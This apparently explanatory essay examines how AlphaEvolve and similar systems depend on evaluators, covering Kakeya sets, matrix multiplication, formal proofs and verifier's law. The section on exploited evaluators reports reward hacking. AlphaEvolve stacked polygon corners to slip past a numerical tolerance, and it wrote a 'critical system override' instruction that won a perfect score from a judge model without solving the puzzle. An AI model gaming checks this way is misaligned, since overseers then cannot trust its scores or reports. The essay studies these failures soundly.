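*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months, while his team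 needed a day or two for each.

One problem is to find small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points have whole-number coordinates that wrap around at a prime p, like hours on a clock. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction of size ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ that works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the set contains 53 of the 125 points.

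The evaluator could test the construction only on particular primes, which doesn't prove that it works for all primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean for a machine to check. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

They also found that the four-dimensional construction was close to one in a published paper they hadn't given to the system. That paper may have been in the language model's training data. The evaluator couldn't detect this, because it checked only whether the set was valid and how small it was.

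The author's knowledge can limit what the search finds even when it doesn't limit what the checker accepts. In an experiment on a related kind of set, AlphaEvolve found only sets much larger than the smallest one known. When Georgiev and colleagues repeated the experiment and told it what size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually matched that size. The evaluator would have accepted the smaller set in either experiment.

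### When the search exploited the evaluator

The same freedom produced outputs the researchers didn't want. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the study's authors, gives an example in *math discovery at scale* (2025). The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they differed only by a tiny numerical error. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, which made the differences between their distances small enough to be accepted.

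Another problem is to find the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's movement as a list of positions, and an evaluator that checked only those positions could accept a sofa that cut through the wall between them. The researchers counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and found new designs for a three-dimensional version.

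In a third experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote questions for a cheaper language model to answer in a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. In the winning question, which a reader quotes in a comment under Tao's post, AlphaEvolve announced a "critical system override" and ordered the model to tell the truth. The question received a perfect score, although AlphaEvolve had not solved the puzzle.

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number. A checker that allows a small error could wrongly accept an approximate method as a record. For multiplying 3 × 3 matrices, the best known exact method takes 23 multiplications, but there are approximate methods that take 20 and whose error can be made as small as we like.

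Exact checks can be slow, but a search doesn't need one for every candidate. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search, run in ordinary decimals, for a better bound on how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two matrices grows as the matrices get very large. The researchers then converted the final answer to fractions and checked it exactly, rounding each logarithm in the direction that couldn't help the claim. The exact check protects the published result, but in training, any false positives from the quick check would already have affected the policy.

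### What the score leaves out

The checker's author still sets the requirement, even when a model meets it in a way the author did not foresee. The matrix evaluator scored solutions by their number of multiplications because its author chose that criterion. It did not measure additions, memory use or the build-up of rounding errors, which also affect a real program's speed and accuracy.

Davis doubts the 48-multiplication result on this point. The method used complex numbers even for real matrices, and one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices would be between 50 and 144. A catalogue at the University of Lille now lists a variant with no complex coefficients, which answers that objection. His broader doubt about the result's practical value remains. Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of about 2% each time the method is applied, and methods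 whose multiplication count grows more slowly with matrix size already exist in theory, although they are too cumbersome to use.

Ordinary software has many more unstated requirements. Suppose a task asks for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the tests check that it returns the right record. One program inserts the name directly into a database command, so somebody could delete the records by typing a command in place of a name. Another avoids this by treating the name as plain data. Both pass the tests and get the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. A program that nobody else can understand or maintain also gets the same reward as a clear one if both pass.

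The checker's author can add a condition that no lookup may change the database. Testing that condition with random inputs designed to look like commands could catch attacks the author never thought of, although someone still has to think of the condition.

Some qualities are hard to state. Novikov and colleagues mention simplicity, which they let a language model grade, but a model used as a judge has the weaknesses described earlier. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. It describes this process as an experiment whose details emerge only as it runs. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours. Both reports can be right if a first evaluator is quick to write but it takes much longer to find out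 what it should have measured.

### Will models master every task that is easy to check?

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) takes the optimistic view. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he argues that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five, and his main example is AlphaEvolve. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also considers verifiability the best predictor of which tasks AI will do well.

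Wei argues that people can make many tasks easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. For example, a good set of tests takes effort to write, but it can then judge any number of programs quickly. He accepts that some claims remain hard to check, such as the claim that a new diet is healthy, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

Alperen Keles, whose earlier post Wei recommends, thinks verification is not enough as a general principle. He argues that a machine checks only the facts a person selected, and asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for a system. The software patches discussed earlier support his argument, since reviewers often couldn't tell which behaviour the developers wanted.

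The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Wei's first property assumes that people have already settled the requirement. That assumption is fair for a contest problem or a Kakeya set, but much less fair for one of his examples, that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website works properly. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not that the site stores its passwords unprotected.

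AlphaEvolve did not always succeed, even when the requirement was settled and solutions were easy to check. It fell short on eight of the 67 problems, and Tao reports that it struggled with some questions about prime numbers despite expert hints. Georgiev and colleagues think it suits problems that need the right combination of known ideas rather than a deep new one. These results come from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what later models can do.

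### A proof of the wrong statement

Formal proof is the strictest check available. It covers every input, including those a generator would never produce, and a correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it is given. But the statement itself can be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program required only an ordered output, Lean would accept a proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

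A statement can also be vacuously true, meaning that its conditions can never be met. No number is both above 5 and below 3, so any claim about all such numbers is true. A mistyped condition can therefore make a theorem trivial to prove, and the opposite mistake can make it impossible to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by machine proof. Faults such as vacuous statements and loopholes in the testing code raised scores, while statements that nobody could prove lowered them.

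Automatic translation adds another source of error. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. The system's precision is 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

A formal statement is usually much shorter than the corresponding program or proof, so it is easier for a person to review. That makes formal proof valuable when the requirement is short, as with sorting. For a website or an accounting system, the full statement might be as long and as hard to get right as the program.

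### Do looser checks make solutions more varied?

A special judge accepts any valid answer, but it doesn't reward variety. Suppose that in a group of eight scheduling programs, six print 1 2 3 4, one prints 3 4 1 2 and one is wrong. The seven correct programs each get an advantage of +0.38, so the common order receives six times as much total reinforcement as the rare one. The policy may still settle on a single way of breaking ties.

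A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one graded by exact match and one by special judges, and count the different valid answers each gives to the same problem. Zheng and colleagues trained such pairs, but they compared the models' success rates, not the variety of their answers. There is no clear evidence from 2026 either way.

A model can lose variety in its solutions even when its success rate doesn't fall. Gupta and Joshi describe three models trained on rewards that the models generated themselves. Overall, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while their success rate on a single attempt stayed level or rose. Those rewards had no outside check, so the figures don't show what training with a special judge would do.

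AlphaEvolve gets its variety from the search instead. Its database is designed to keep different kinds of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones. Georgiev and colleagues also found that adding a weaker, cheaper language model sometimes beat using only the strongest one, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions were worse on average but more varied.
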